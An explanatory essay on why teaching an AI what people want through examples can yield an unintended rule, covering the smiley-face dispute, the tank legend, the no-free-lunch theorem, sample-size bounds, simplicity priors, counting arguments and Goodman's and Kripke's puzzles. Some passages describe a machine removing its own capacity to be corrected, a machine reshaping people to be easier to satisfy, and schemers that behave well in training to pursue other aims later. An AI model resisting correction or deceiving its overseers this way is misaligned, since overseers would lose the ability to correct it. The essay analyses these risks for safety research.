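# Teaching an AI system what people want by examples: how an unstated rule is inferred, and how it fails on unseen cases

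## What does it mean to teach a wish by examples?

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to have a machine learn its goals from evidence about what people want instead of from a programmer's definition. The evidence is mostly examples. A teacher shows the machine particular cases with a verdict on each, and the machine works out a way of judging new cases. Any finite set of examples fits more than one way of judging, so the machine can learn one that the teacher never meant. Researchers have argued over this weakness since the early 2000s.

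Examples are attractive because people can recognise far more than they can define. Anyone can point to the cat in a video, but a definition of "cat" in terms of pixels is difficult if not impossible to write, so engineers train a recogniser on pictures of cats. This example comes from Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. Cruelty is also easier to recognise than to define. People agree about most cruel acts they witness, but would struggle to write a definition that includes neglect but not surgery. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that this is because the mechanisms by which living things tell good from bad evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, so no single utility function (a formula that gives every outcome a number)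 can replace them.

Goals that people write by hand also leave things out. Suppose someone tells a very capable machine to cure cancer without harming the patient. Soares points out that this instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. The programmer can add prohibitions, but only against harms that come to mind. Soares gives a small, real example from 2002, when Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillating circuit. Nobody had thought to forbid radios, and the program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift one that amplified signals from nearby machines.

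### Six things from a fridge

Suppose the owner of a flat wants a lodger to clear out the fridge every Friday, and shows the lodger what to do using six items. The owner throws away sour milk, slimy ham and a mouldy yoghurt, and keeps fresh milk, new eggs and an unopened pack of butter. Each item together with its verdict is an example. A rule is any way of assigning a verdict to every possible case, whether or not anyone can put it into words. The intended rule is the one the owner would, on reflection, want applied to new cases, which here is roughly to throw away what is no longer good to eat.

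Everything in the bin happened to be past its printed date, and everything kept was within it. "Throw away whatever is past its date" is therefore a rival rule, one that gives the same result as the intended rule on every example given but a different result on some unseen case. A hard cheese two days past its date is such a case, because the owner would keep it but the date rule would send it to the bin. If the owner had held up the cheese and said "keep", it would have been a contrast case, an example chosen because the two rules lead to different decisions about it.

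Generalisation is how a learner judges or acts in cases it was not shown. The six examples do not determine how a lodger will generalise. A lodger who has stacked supermarket shelves may go by the dates and one who cooks may go by the smell, and both rules fit all six items. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to favour one rule that fits the examples over another, apart from the examples themselves.

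The lodger then does the same favour for the owner's mother, whose fridge holds home-made jam and leftovers in unmarked tubs. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the kinds of case seen in training and those seen in use. Following the date rule at home led to the odd mistake with cheese, but here the lodger throws away nothing, however old, because nothing has a date on it.

Labelled cases, like the six items, are one kind of example. The owner could instead give a demonstration, clearing out the fridge while the lodger watches, or make choices, saying which of two doubtful items should go first. Demonstrations and choices carry different information from labels, but they also leave more than one rule possible. A lodger who watches the owner bin the milk, the ham and the yoghurt still cannot tell whether the owner was going by the date or the mould.

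### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

The dispute that gave this problem its place in AI safety began with Bill Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column in the magazine *Computer Graphics*. Hibbard wanted to make machines far more intelligent than people safe to live with. Hibbard thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would not work because laws are ambiguous and applying them takes judgement, and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". The column proposed giving machines the right emotions instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour led to it. Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that simply maximised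 average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so the column recommended a mother's love for each of her children as the model.

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, circulated a draft book chapter that used the column as an example of technical failure. Yudkowsky asked whether a network that had learned to recognise smiling faces would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as one. If so, a superintelligence that used the network as its values might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

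Hibbard objected at once in a mailing-list message, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006). By the time anyone can build a superintelligence, Hibbard wrote, it will recognize human expressions better than people do and "will certainly not be fooled". Hibbard's summary of the dispute, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), calls the scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

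Yudkowsky replied, also under the heading *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), that the machine's intelligence was irrelevant. A network the size of a galaxy could arrive at the same classification from the same examples, and that classification looks foolish only when compared with what the programmers intended. The error would also be found too late to correct, because no one can mark a molecular smiley face as wrong until the machine is powerful enough to make one.

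The disagreement arose from two meanings of "telling apart", distinguishing and classifying. In a later message, which Hibbard's reply of 15 June 2006 quotes in full, Yudkowsky granted that a superintelligence could distinguish a molecular smiley face from a smiling person. Any program that compares two images and finds them unequal can do this. Classifying requires sorting new cases into "good" and "bad" as the teacher would, and the images don't contain the information needed to do that. Hibbard replied that people constantly rely on shared classifications, and that human consensus is very clear that a molecular smiley face is not a human. Hibbard also argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as people do if agreement with people reinforces its classifications.

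That is a better reply than the one about being fooled. Hibbard also now rejected hard-wired recognition, which a 2004 paper had already replaced with two learning processes that run side by side. One learns to recognise people and their happiness, and keeps learning from whether people agree with it. The other learns behaviour from the happiness that the first recognises. In another message that June, Hibbard (2006) defined happiness as "long-term life satisfaction" rather than a pleasant sensation. People whose pleasure centres were permanently switched on would not have it.

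Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) gives the best-known version of the case against Hibbard. In its example, a training set has three smiles marked good, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car marked bad. Later the machine sees a new smile, more frowns and cats, some galaxies, and two molecular smiley faces. One possible rule accepts only the new smile, while another also accepts the molecular faces. Both fit all eleven training cases, as do a vast number of other rules. Since the examples don't single out one rule, which one the machine adopts depends on how it learns, and which one is correct depends on what the teacher wants.

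Yudkowsky also explained why the difficulty is easy to miss. People judge a borderline case by drawing on everything they care about, but the judgment feels like plain perception, so it seems obvious to them that something is not a smile. If they were sorting paintings, the same people might find it obvious that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. Some cases also call for moral thinking that no one has yet done. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach a machine whether switching off a brain-damaged patient's life support is murder, because no ancient Greek was on life support and no one considered the question when labelling the pictures.

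Yudkowsky was right on the narrow point that being able to tell two things apart does not determine which of them counts as good. Hibbard's revised design is harder to dismiss, because a learner that keeps receiving human verdicts can be corrected about molecular faces. This works only if the correction arrives before the machine acts on a large scale and the machine still responds to it. Yudkowsky thought the revision only moved the problem, since a machine that seeks human agreement could mass-produce things that resemble people agreeing. Whether it would do so again depends on how it generalises "agreement" to cases outside its training.

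In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard conceded that the machine would modify human beings so that they became easier to satisfy. Hibbard still rejected the smiley-face argument, but wrote that this problem made it moot. Soares cites the note as an admission of the flaw that Yudkowsky had alleged, but Hibbard admitted a different one, which could occur even if the machine made no mistake about who is human or who is satisfied.

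### The tanks and the weather

Yudkowsky's draft had set Hibbard's proposal beside a story that machine learning teachers had been telling for years. In Yudkowsky's version, the US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, then train the network on half of each set. The network sorts the unused half without a mistake, but on the Pentagon's own photographs it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny days instead of detecting tanks.

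Yudkowsky offered this as a parable that might or might not be true, and it is probably false. The writer Gwern Branwen collected dozens of tellings for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original source. The tellings disagree about the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the giveaway was cloud, shadow or the way the film was developed. Some put the tanks under cloud and others in sunshine, as does the oldest printed version Branwen found, a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. The Dreyfuses called the story a "legend" there, but Hubert dropped the word when he retold it in a book the same year. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman followed up a promising set of military images, but the 1992 article ruled it out as the source.

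Branwen suggests a plausible origin for the tale. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, at the company Philco-Ford, built an early network that recognised tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, so no one could publish them. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered attending a talk on such a network at about that time and telling the speaker that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, and Fredkin's suspicion may have been wrong, because the Philco-Ford group was already using a processing step that removed overall brightness from the images. Branwen supposes that listeners repeated the remark until it was told as an established result.

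Real cases of the same kind exist, but they are less clear-cut. Branwen cites a 2019 comparison by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues in which one image classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs, while a neural network with the same task used the horse itself. In a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, the performance of a car recogniser built from one collection of images fell from 57% to 36% on another collection. The loss was serious, but the recogniser had still learned a good deal about cars. Branwen concludes that the danger is real and that the tank story exaggerates it. The argument about rival rules does not depend on the tank story, because the smiley-face data set was constructed to make the same point. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained systems fail in this way.

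### Three ways for the lesson to go wrong

Soares divided the problems with learning values from labelled cases into three kinds. The first is unforeseen inductions, where the learner infers a rule from its examples that nobody anticipated. The second is that the learner may change how it represents the world, and the third is that it may have an incentive to resist correction. What follows deals mainly with unforeseen inductions, but the other two can make the teaching fail even when the examples are good.

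A system can resist correction because it acts on its current values and has no automatic reason to adopt better ones. Soares imagines a machine that gives high ratings to outcomes full of animatronic figures mimicking happiness. The machine predicts that further training examples would lower those ratings and that it would then build fewer figures. If it can remove the part of itself that learns from examples, doing so scores well by its current ratings. Researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist being corrected or shut down, and Soares knew of no complete proposal for building one. Understanding what its designers intended does not make a system share that goal, just as people know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives without feeling that they have made a mistake.

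Even a simple goal can fail when a machine changes how it represents the world. Suppose programmers want a machine to produce diamond. Their physics is atomic, so they label each training outcome by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds these atoms in the machine's model of the world. The machine then discovers nuclear physics and adopts a better model, made of protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool searches the new model for carbon atoms and finds none. Every outcome now counts as containing no diamond, so the machine is indifferent among them, except for a tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere in the universe. Everything the machine does then depends on that probability.

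The machine in this story has lost track of what its labels referred to, though every label is correct and it has not learned a rival rule about diamond. A person would say at once that "carbon" had meant a nucleus with six protons all along, and the machine needs a way to reach the same conclusion. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) introduced the problem. An ontology is the set of things that a model of the world contains. Soares suggested that a machine might return to the raw observations behind its training examples and work out again what the teachers had been labelling. In 2015 this was a research direction, far from a usable method.

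A learner can infer a rule its teachers did not foresee even if it never discovers new physics or rewrites itself. A training set might give high ratings to real, happy people and low ratings to pointless suffering, with every label correct. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. Soares finds it entirely plausible that no one would think to include an animatronic figure with a low rating, because the point seems too obvious. A cautious learner could ask about such gaps, but it might ask about wind patterns long before it asked about brains. Testing is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people who leave a case out of the training set are likely to leave it out of the test set too. In the tank story, the photographs that the researchers held back for testing had the same weather as the ones they used for training.

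## How many rules fit the same examples, and what picks one?

A toy version of the smiley-face problem is small enough that we can count the rules. Suppose a machine describes everything by four yes-or-no attributes: smiling, alive, consenting and human-sized. That makes 2^4 = 16 possible cases. A willing, smiling adult has all four attributes, and a molecular smiley face has only the smile. A rule labels each case good or bad, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules.

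The teacher gives two examples: a willing, smiling adult, marked good, and the same adult without the smile, marked bad. These settle two of the 16 cases. Each of the other 14 could still be good or bad, so 2^14 = 16,384 rules fit the examples. One is the rule the teacher has in mind. Another is that anything with a smile is good. Most of the rest follow no pattern and can only be stated by listing the verdict for each case.

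As a group, the rules that fit the examples give no guidance on a new case. For every fitting rule that labels the molecular smiley face good, another labels it bad and gives the same labels to the other 15 cases. So the rules split evenly, with 8,192 giving each label, and the same is true for every case the machine has not seen. More examples leave fewer fitting rules, but those still split evenly on each unseen case. After 15 examples, two rules are left, and they give the sixteenth case opposite labels.

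The machine does much better if it can only use lists of required attributes, such as "smiling and alive". There are 16 such lists, including the empty one, which accepts everything. All 16 accept the willing, smiling adult. The example without a smile eliminates the eight lists that don't require one. Of the eight that remain, only the list that requires just "smiling" accepts the molecular face. The other seven reject it, even though the machine has never seen such a face.

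Three contrast cases, each lacking a different attribute, narrow the lists to one. The body of someone who agreed before death to be posed with a smile lacks only life. If the teacher marks it bad, the lists that don't require life drop out, and if the teacher marks it good, the lists that do require it drop out. Either way, four lists remain. A person forced to smile lacks only consent, and the verdict on that case leaves two. The last case is a living, willing, smiling creature the size of a grain of rice, and the verdict on it leaves one. The same five examples would leave 2,048 rules for a machine that wasn't restricted to these lists. Any unseen case would be good under half of those rules and bad under the other half.

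In gaining this speed, the machine loses the ability to learn some rules. Suppose the teacher thinks that consent matters only for living things, so a life-sized smiling snowman is fine but a person forced to smile is not. Any list that accepts the snowman, which has neither life nor consent, also accepts the forced smiler, who lacks only consent, so no list can express this teacher's rule. Yet if the teacher doesn't care about size and marks the five examples above correctly, exactly one list, "smiling and consenting", fits them all. The machine then has no competing rule and no sign of a problem, but it will wrongly reject the snowman.

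Restricting the machine to lists is one form of inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without such a bias cannot go beyond its examples, and *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) treats this as a central insight of machine learning. Yudkowsky's *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008) concludes that learning "is nearly all inductive bias". It uses an example from Mitchell's textbook, in which a machine learns which days are good for tennis from the sky, temperature, humidity and wind. There are 24 kinds of day, which allow 109 rules in a simple list format and 16,777,216 without that restriction. The need for a bias grows very quickly with the number of attributes. With forty yes-or-no attributes, about 64 examples could pick out one list, provided each example eliminates half of those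 remaining. An unrestricted learner would have to see every possible case, more than a trillion of them.

### No free lunch

The even split holds beyond the toy example. *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gives the general result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. If every possible target rule is equally likely to be the right one, and errors are measured only on cases outside the training set, all learning methods have the same expected error, which is one half when there are two possible verdicts. In the toy example, a machine that has seen two cases must judge the other 14. Whatever verdicts it gives, it gets seven wrong on average across the 16,384 rules that still fit.

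Engineers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means holding back some of the examples and keeping the method that best predicts the held-back ones. Wolpert showed that, by the same average, keeping the method that predicts them worst does just as well.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with someone who guesses each morning, for three days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories of tasty and nasty mornings, and 128 ways of guessing from what has happened so far. Each way of guessing makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two in another three, and three in the last. Across all eight histories, then, someone who expects tomorrow to resemble today does no better than someone who expects the opposite.

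The weak point is the assumption that all targets are equally likely. Under this assumption, however many bowls of oatmeal a person has eaten, the next one is still a fifty-fifty guess. Bharat Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this describes "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Wolpert argued that any other weighting might favour a bad method as easily as a good one, so whoever uses a method has to show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert also needed to justify the equal weighting and never did.

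They keep a weaker claim that doesn't need the assumption. Any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. No method is best everywhere, but one can still be better than another at a particular job. They add that many standard methods don't work from data alone. An engineer supplies both the examples and a set of rules to choose from, and we can fairly expect the method to do only as well as that set allows.

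The choice of set can rest on knowledge of the subject. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (2025) adapts an example about crystals from the philosopher John Norton. A chemist who believes that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form can examine one sample of a salt and draw a conclusion about all other samples of that salt. Someone who wants to teach a machine from a few examples needs background knowledge about what people want that is as good as the chemist's knowledge of crystals, and the machine needs it too.

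### How many examples are enough?

Once the set of rules is fixed, there is a standard formula for how many examples a learner needs. Suppose the set includes the intended rule, the teacher makes no mistakes, and the learner always picks a rule that fits every example. Mohri, in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, a lecture for a machine learning course, proves a guarantee that holds whenever

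m ≥ (1/ε) (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)).

Here m is the number of examples, |H| is the number of rules in the set H, and ln is the natural logarithm. The teacher chooses ε, the largest acceptable share of future cases that the learned rule gets wrong, and δ, the largest acceptable chance that an unlucky batch of examples leads to a rule with an error rate above ε. Researchers call this a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, with δ setting the "probably" and ε the "approximately".

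If each of the four attributes can be required, forbidden or ignored, there are 3^4 = 81 possible rules. With both tolerances at 5%, the formula gives 20 × (ln 81 + ln 20) ≈ 20 × (4.39 + 3.00) = 147.8, so 148 examples are enough. The five well-chosen examples from earlier are also enough, because the willing, smiling adult eliminates every rule that forbids an attribute, which leaves the 16 lists. The formula gives a much larger number because it assumes that examples turn up at random, with many repeats.

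To prove the formula, we call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of cases. A bad rule fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m of them with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), where e is about 2.718. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them fits all the examples is at most |H| e^(−εm). If we require this bound to be at most δ and solve for m, we get the formula.

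The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so a learner can consider a very large set of rules without needing many examples. With forty attributes, each required, forbidden or ignored, there are about 12 billion billion rules, and 939 examples are enough. A learner that allows every possible rule on forty attributes would need about 15 trillion examples by the same formula. That is more than the number of possible cases, so the guarantee then holds mainly because the learner will already have seen most of what comes up. It is compatible with Wolpert's theorem for the same reason, since that theorem ignores every case the learner has seen.

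The most important assumption for teaching values is that future cases come from the same source as the examples, in the same proportions. Suppose all the training photographs show living, willing, life-sized adults, some smiling and some not. The eight lists that require a smile give the same answer for every such photograph, so even a million photographs would not rule out any of the eight. A learner that settled on "smiling" alone would make no errors on cases like these and would satisfy the guarantee. But if a fifth of the things it later judges are molecular smiley faces, it will get that fifth wrong.

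If the mix of cases shifts after training but no kind becomes more than three times as common, the error rate can at most triple. No such limit holds for a kind of case that never appeared in training, which is why *Magical Categories* warns that success in training offers no statistical assurance once the context changes. Sterkenburg points out that theorists assume an unchanging source of examples partly for mathematical convenience. In practice, sources do change. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from post codes on mail that passed through Buffalo, New York, and they noted failures on styles of handwriting missing from the training set.

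Even without a shift, the guarantee limits only the average error. A learner can meet a 5% tolerance and still be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 4% of cases.

### The pull of simpler rules

A learner restricted to lists can never learn a rule that isn't a list. A weaker bias allows every rule but gives simpler ones more weight. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out the most general form of this idea. His method gives each possible computer program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. The learner discards the programs that conflict with its observations and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. No computer can carry this out in full, because no procedure can work out what every program will eventually do, but the method remains a standard idealisation of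 learning.

The weights depend on the language in which the programs are written. Eight rules fit the teacher's first two examples. If each attribute a rule names adds two bits to its length, each one cuts the rule's weight to a quarter. In one language, a rule names the attributes it requires. In another, a smile must belong to a living, willing, human-sized thing to count as good, and a rule names any of these attributes that it waives. Both languages can express all eight rules.

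| Required besides a smile | Number of rules | Weight of each if rules name what they require | Weight of each if rules name what they waive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 51.2% | 0.8% |
| One attribute | 3 | 12.8% | 3.2% |
| Two attributes | 3 | 3.2% | 12.8% |
| All three | 1 | 0.8% | 51.2% |

Only the rule in the top row accepts a molecular smiley face. A learner that uses the first language therefore accepts the face by a narrow majority, even though a plain count of the rules is seven to one against it. A learner that uses the second language rejects it by 124 to 1, although both learners have seen the same examples and prefer simple rules. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related point with an invented colour word, "grue".

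Defenders of Solomonoff's scheme point out that the choice of language matters less as observations accumulate, because translating a rule from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translating program. This helps a learner that keeps finding out whether its predictions were right, but not one choosing between rules that agree on everything it will observe before it has to act, because no observation can then change their relative weights.

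The simplest rule that fits the examples isn't always the intended one, even when rules are written in a sensible language. In the fridge example, "throw away whatever is past its date" is simpler than anything the owner would say about when cheese has gone off. Human wishes come with exceptions, and each exception makes a rule longer. A system with a strong preference for short rules will leave out the exceptions that the examples don't illustrate.

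Simplicity has a firmer connection with success in the sample-size formula, where a smaller set of rules needs fewer examples. The guarantee depends on the size of the set, so any 81 rules get the same one, even bizarre rules chosen at random, as long as the intended rule is among them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds that recent explanations of why neural networks generalise shift between the simplicity of a set of models and the simplicity of individual models. The classical theory calls a whole class of models simple and has a proof that links this to generalisation. The newer accounts say that training favours simple individual models among the many that fit the data perfectly, but no such proof supports them.

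### Do the numbers predict failure?

*Magical Categories* holds that the rule a machine learns depends on how it performs induction. Yudkowsky's huge numbers can still suggest that, if nearly every rule that fits the examples is wrong, a trained machine will almost certainly learn a wrong one. Other writers have applied this reasoning to an AI's goals. In a report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith considered AI systems that behave well in training so that they can pursue other aims later. Carlsmith argued that, other things equal, training should be expected to produce a schemer, because a very wide range of goals could lead a system to scheme, while honest good behaviour requires fairly specific ones.

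In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Their example is a network trained on 992 sums to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of rules that fit all 992 sums has more than 430 million digits, and the share of those rules that get even half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. The network still learned to add numbers it had not seen. The same reasoning also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can express more rules, but wider networks usually generalise better.

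The network could have learned one of the bad rules. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained "poisoned" networks that were almost perfect on the training set but no better than chance on new cases. The parameters of these networks, the adjustable numbers inside them, had values similar to those of the good networks. Ordinary training still produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new cases.

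The principle of indifference is that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should treat all of them as equally likely. It fails here because its answer depends on how the outcomes are described. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a blog post, uses Bertrand's paradox to show this. The paradox concerns the probability that a random line across a circle, from edge to edge, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. Choosing the line's two ends at random gives one third. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the line through it at a right angle to the radius gives a half, and choosing the line's midpoint at random inside the circle gives a quarter. The probability is undefined until someone says how the line is drawn. Similarly, a count of possible AI goals doesn't determine how likely each one is until someone says how training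 selects them.

Evan Hubinger and others defended counting in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay. They argued that the critics had counted the wrong things. One should count the settings of a network, and a simple rule corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one. Suppose a machine stores one of the eight lists in eight bits of memory, using two bits for each required attribute and ignoring the rest. "Smiling" alone uses two bits, so the other six can hold anything, and 64 settings produce this rule. A list of two attributes has 16 settings, a list of three has four, and the full list has one. These are the same proportions as the weights in the table's first language, so counting settings gives the same preference for simple rules. It also implies that networks should generalise, as they do.

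Some direct evidence supports this view. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), researchers estimated the volume of the region around a trained network's settings in which its behaviour stays the same. This volume was smaller for poisoned networks than for networks that generalised well, as the theory predicts. The measure is approximate, and a large volume doesn't prove that training finds a network because of it, since training moves through the space of possible settings step by step instead of picking a point at random.

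The corrected argument is sounder than the crude one but proves less. One commenter on the essay asked what counting still adds once every rule has a weight. A person who has seen a coin land heads 600 times in 1,000 can be confident that it is biased, although nearly every possible guess about the exact bias is wrong. Another replied that even among the rules that training favours, only a small minority do what people want. That may be true, but it is a claim about the inductive bias of neural networks, and counting cannot establish it. The blog post's author makes a similar point with animals, supposing that only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers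 actually train a system.

The critics' evidence is also limited. In the addition example, almost all the rules the network didn't learn were patternless, and the test problems were sums of the same kind as the training problems. The network's success shows that training strongly favors rules with a pattern, but not which rule it will produce when several have one, as "smiling", "smiling and alive" and "smiling and consenting" all do. Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that networks that do well in training tend to do well on somewhat different test sets too. That is reassuring about ordinary changes of context, but not about cases like the molecular smiley face, where a simple rival rule gives the opposite answer. Networks' biases also suit some subjects better than others. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* reports an argument that a common network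 design is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to learning from tables of data.

Belrose and Pope also reply that rival rules matter only if they lead to different behaviour in situations a system is likely to meet. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection could never settle whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, because snapping at either would feed it equally well. Belrose and Pope answer that it makes no difference to the frog. The task for evolution, and for AI training, is to produce behaviour that works in the situations that will actually arise.

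That is true for a frog in a pond full of flies. It is less reassuring for a machine that acts on what it has learned, because its actions help determine which situations arise. A frog that could make black dots would soon have many more dots than flies to snap at, and it would starve if it wanted dots rather than flies.

Online commenters have raised the simpler objection to Yudkowsky's essay that a present-day language model, asked about molecular smiley faces, doesn't mistake them for what people want. This is good evidence that training on a lot of human writing gives a model the kind of background the toy machine lacked. Others replied that a model trained to give answers people rate highly would give the same answer whatever rule governed its behaviour elsewhere. Its answer about smiley faces is one more example that fits both the intended rule and some of its rivals. Telling those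 rules apart takes experiments in which several patterned rules fit the training examples but give different answers on the test cases.

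## Do values form a pattern that examples can show?

Counting rules assumes that the teacher's verdicts follow a pattern a learner could find. Some philosophers have argued that past cases never settle which rule a person is following, even in arithmetic. Others have argued that a word like "cruel" covers acts with nothing in common except their cruelty, so a learner could not learn its meaning from neutral descriptions of the acts.

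### Green and grue

Every emerald examined so far has been green, so people expect the next one to be green. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how little the emeralds themselves support this expectation. A thing is grue if it is examined before some future date, such as the start of 2050, and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. Someone who reasons from past grue emeralds to future ones will expect those first examined in 2050 to be blue. This would not require any stone to change colour, because the emeralds still in the ground could have been blue all along.

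One objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before 2050 if they are blue, and to everything else if it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", because a green thing is grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise. A preference for simple rules has the same weakness, because what counts as simple changes with the language, as the smile example showed.

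Goodman's own answer relies on how words have been used in the past. People have made many predictions with "green" and none with "grue", so "green" is better "entrenched", and when two predictions conflict we should keep the one that uses the better entrenched word. This gives the right result for emeralds, but it describes the inferences people make without explaining why those inferences should succeed. The 1965 article *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argued that entrenchment does not solve the riddle. A long record of use may also fail to settle a new case. "Alive" was well entrenched before ventilators existed, but its past use did not settle whether it applied to a brain-dead patient on a ventilator.

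In *Natural Kinds* (1969), W. V. Quine proposed that people are born with a sense of which things are alike, and that they generalise within the groups it picks out. To them, a green emerald looks like another green emerald but not like a blue one, even if the green and blue ones are both grue. Animals whose sense of likeness misled them about food or danger tended to die before reproducing, so the sense that survived fits the world fairly well. Science then improves on it, for instance by grouping whales with mammals instead of fish. On Quine's account, two people usually generalise alike because they share this inheritance. A learner without it might not generalise as they do, and even people have less reason to trust it on matters that never affected their ancestors' survival.

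### What did "plus" mean?

Goodman asked which prediction the past supports, while Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), asked whether there is any fact about which rule a person was following. He took the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work but didn't claim that Wittgenstein would have put it the same way.

Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

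| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 30 | 42 | 42 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

The two functions agree on all 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, and disagree on all of the infinitely many other pairs. A pupil could work through all 3,249 sums without a mistake and still have no past answer that counts against the sceptic's claim.

The pupil might reply that addition is the method of counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But the pupil has counted only a limited number of heaps. Perhaps "count" meant counting as usual unless one of the two heaps had 57 or more marbles, and then answering 5.

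A better reply is that the person would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke objected first that some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime, so there is no answer the person would have given. His second objection was that people are disposed to make mistakes. If what someone would say determined what they meant, a pupil who always forgets to carry the one would be correctly computing a function other than addition. The second objection is also a problem for the fridge example, where the intended rule was the one the owner would want "on reflection". That phrase is meant to exclude the owner's mistakes, but someone still has to decide when reflection has corrected a mistake and when it has introduced one.

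Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about an individual determines what they mean by a word. We say that someone means addition by "plus" when their answers agree with other people's often enough. The community is then the standard, which works for sums but gives no guidance where the community has no settled response.

David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) gives an influential reply, arguing that past use only partly fixes what a word means. The naturalness of the possible meanings also matters. Some properties are "natural", meaning that they mark real similarities in the world, while others are arbitrary collections. Mass and electric charge are good candidates for perfectly natural properties. Other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones. A word has the most natural meaning that fits a person's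 use of it, so "plus" means addition and "green" means green. Speakers of the grue language can't reverse this by starting from different words, because how natural a property is depends on the world and not on vocabulary.

Lewis had to assume that some properties really are more natural than others. Even if they are, this helps a teacher only when the intended rule is more natural than the other rules that fit the examples. That is plausible for addition but less so for values, because the curve of a smile probably has a much shorter physical definition than being glad of the life one leads. A learner that favors natural properties might well learn the curve instead of the gladness.

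### Can an outsider learn "cruel"?

Nobody outside philosophy would seriously consider "grue" or "quus", but with value words it is hard to find even one sensible description that fits all the cases. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes several examples from other philosophers. Margaret Little observes that it might be cruel to kick a dog, tease a sensitive person, or leave a friend off the guest list for a party, while a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap is not being cruel. Simon Kirchin imagines an adult who won't share chocolate with a small child. This may be cruel, but it can be kind if the adult is worried about the child's teeth. If someone has just hurt the child's feelings, sharing may be kinder after all. There is no obvious limit to the facts that could change the verdict again.

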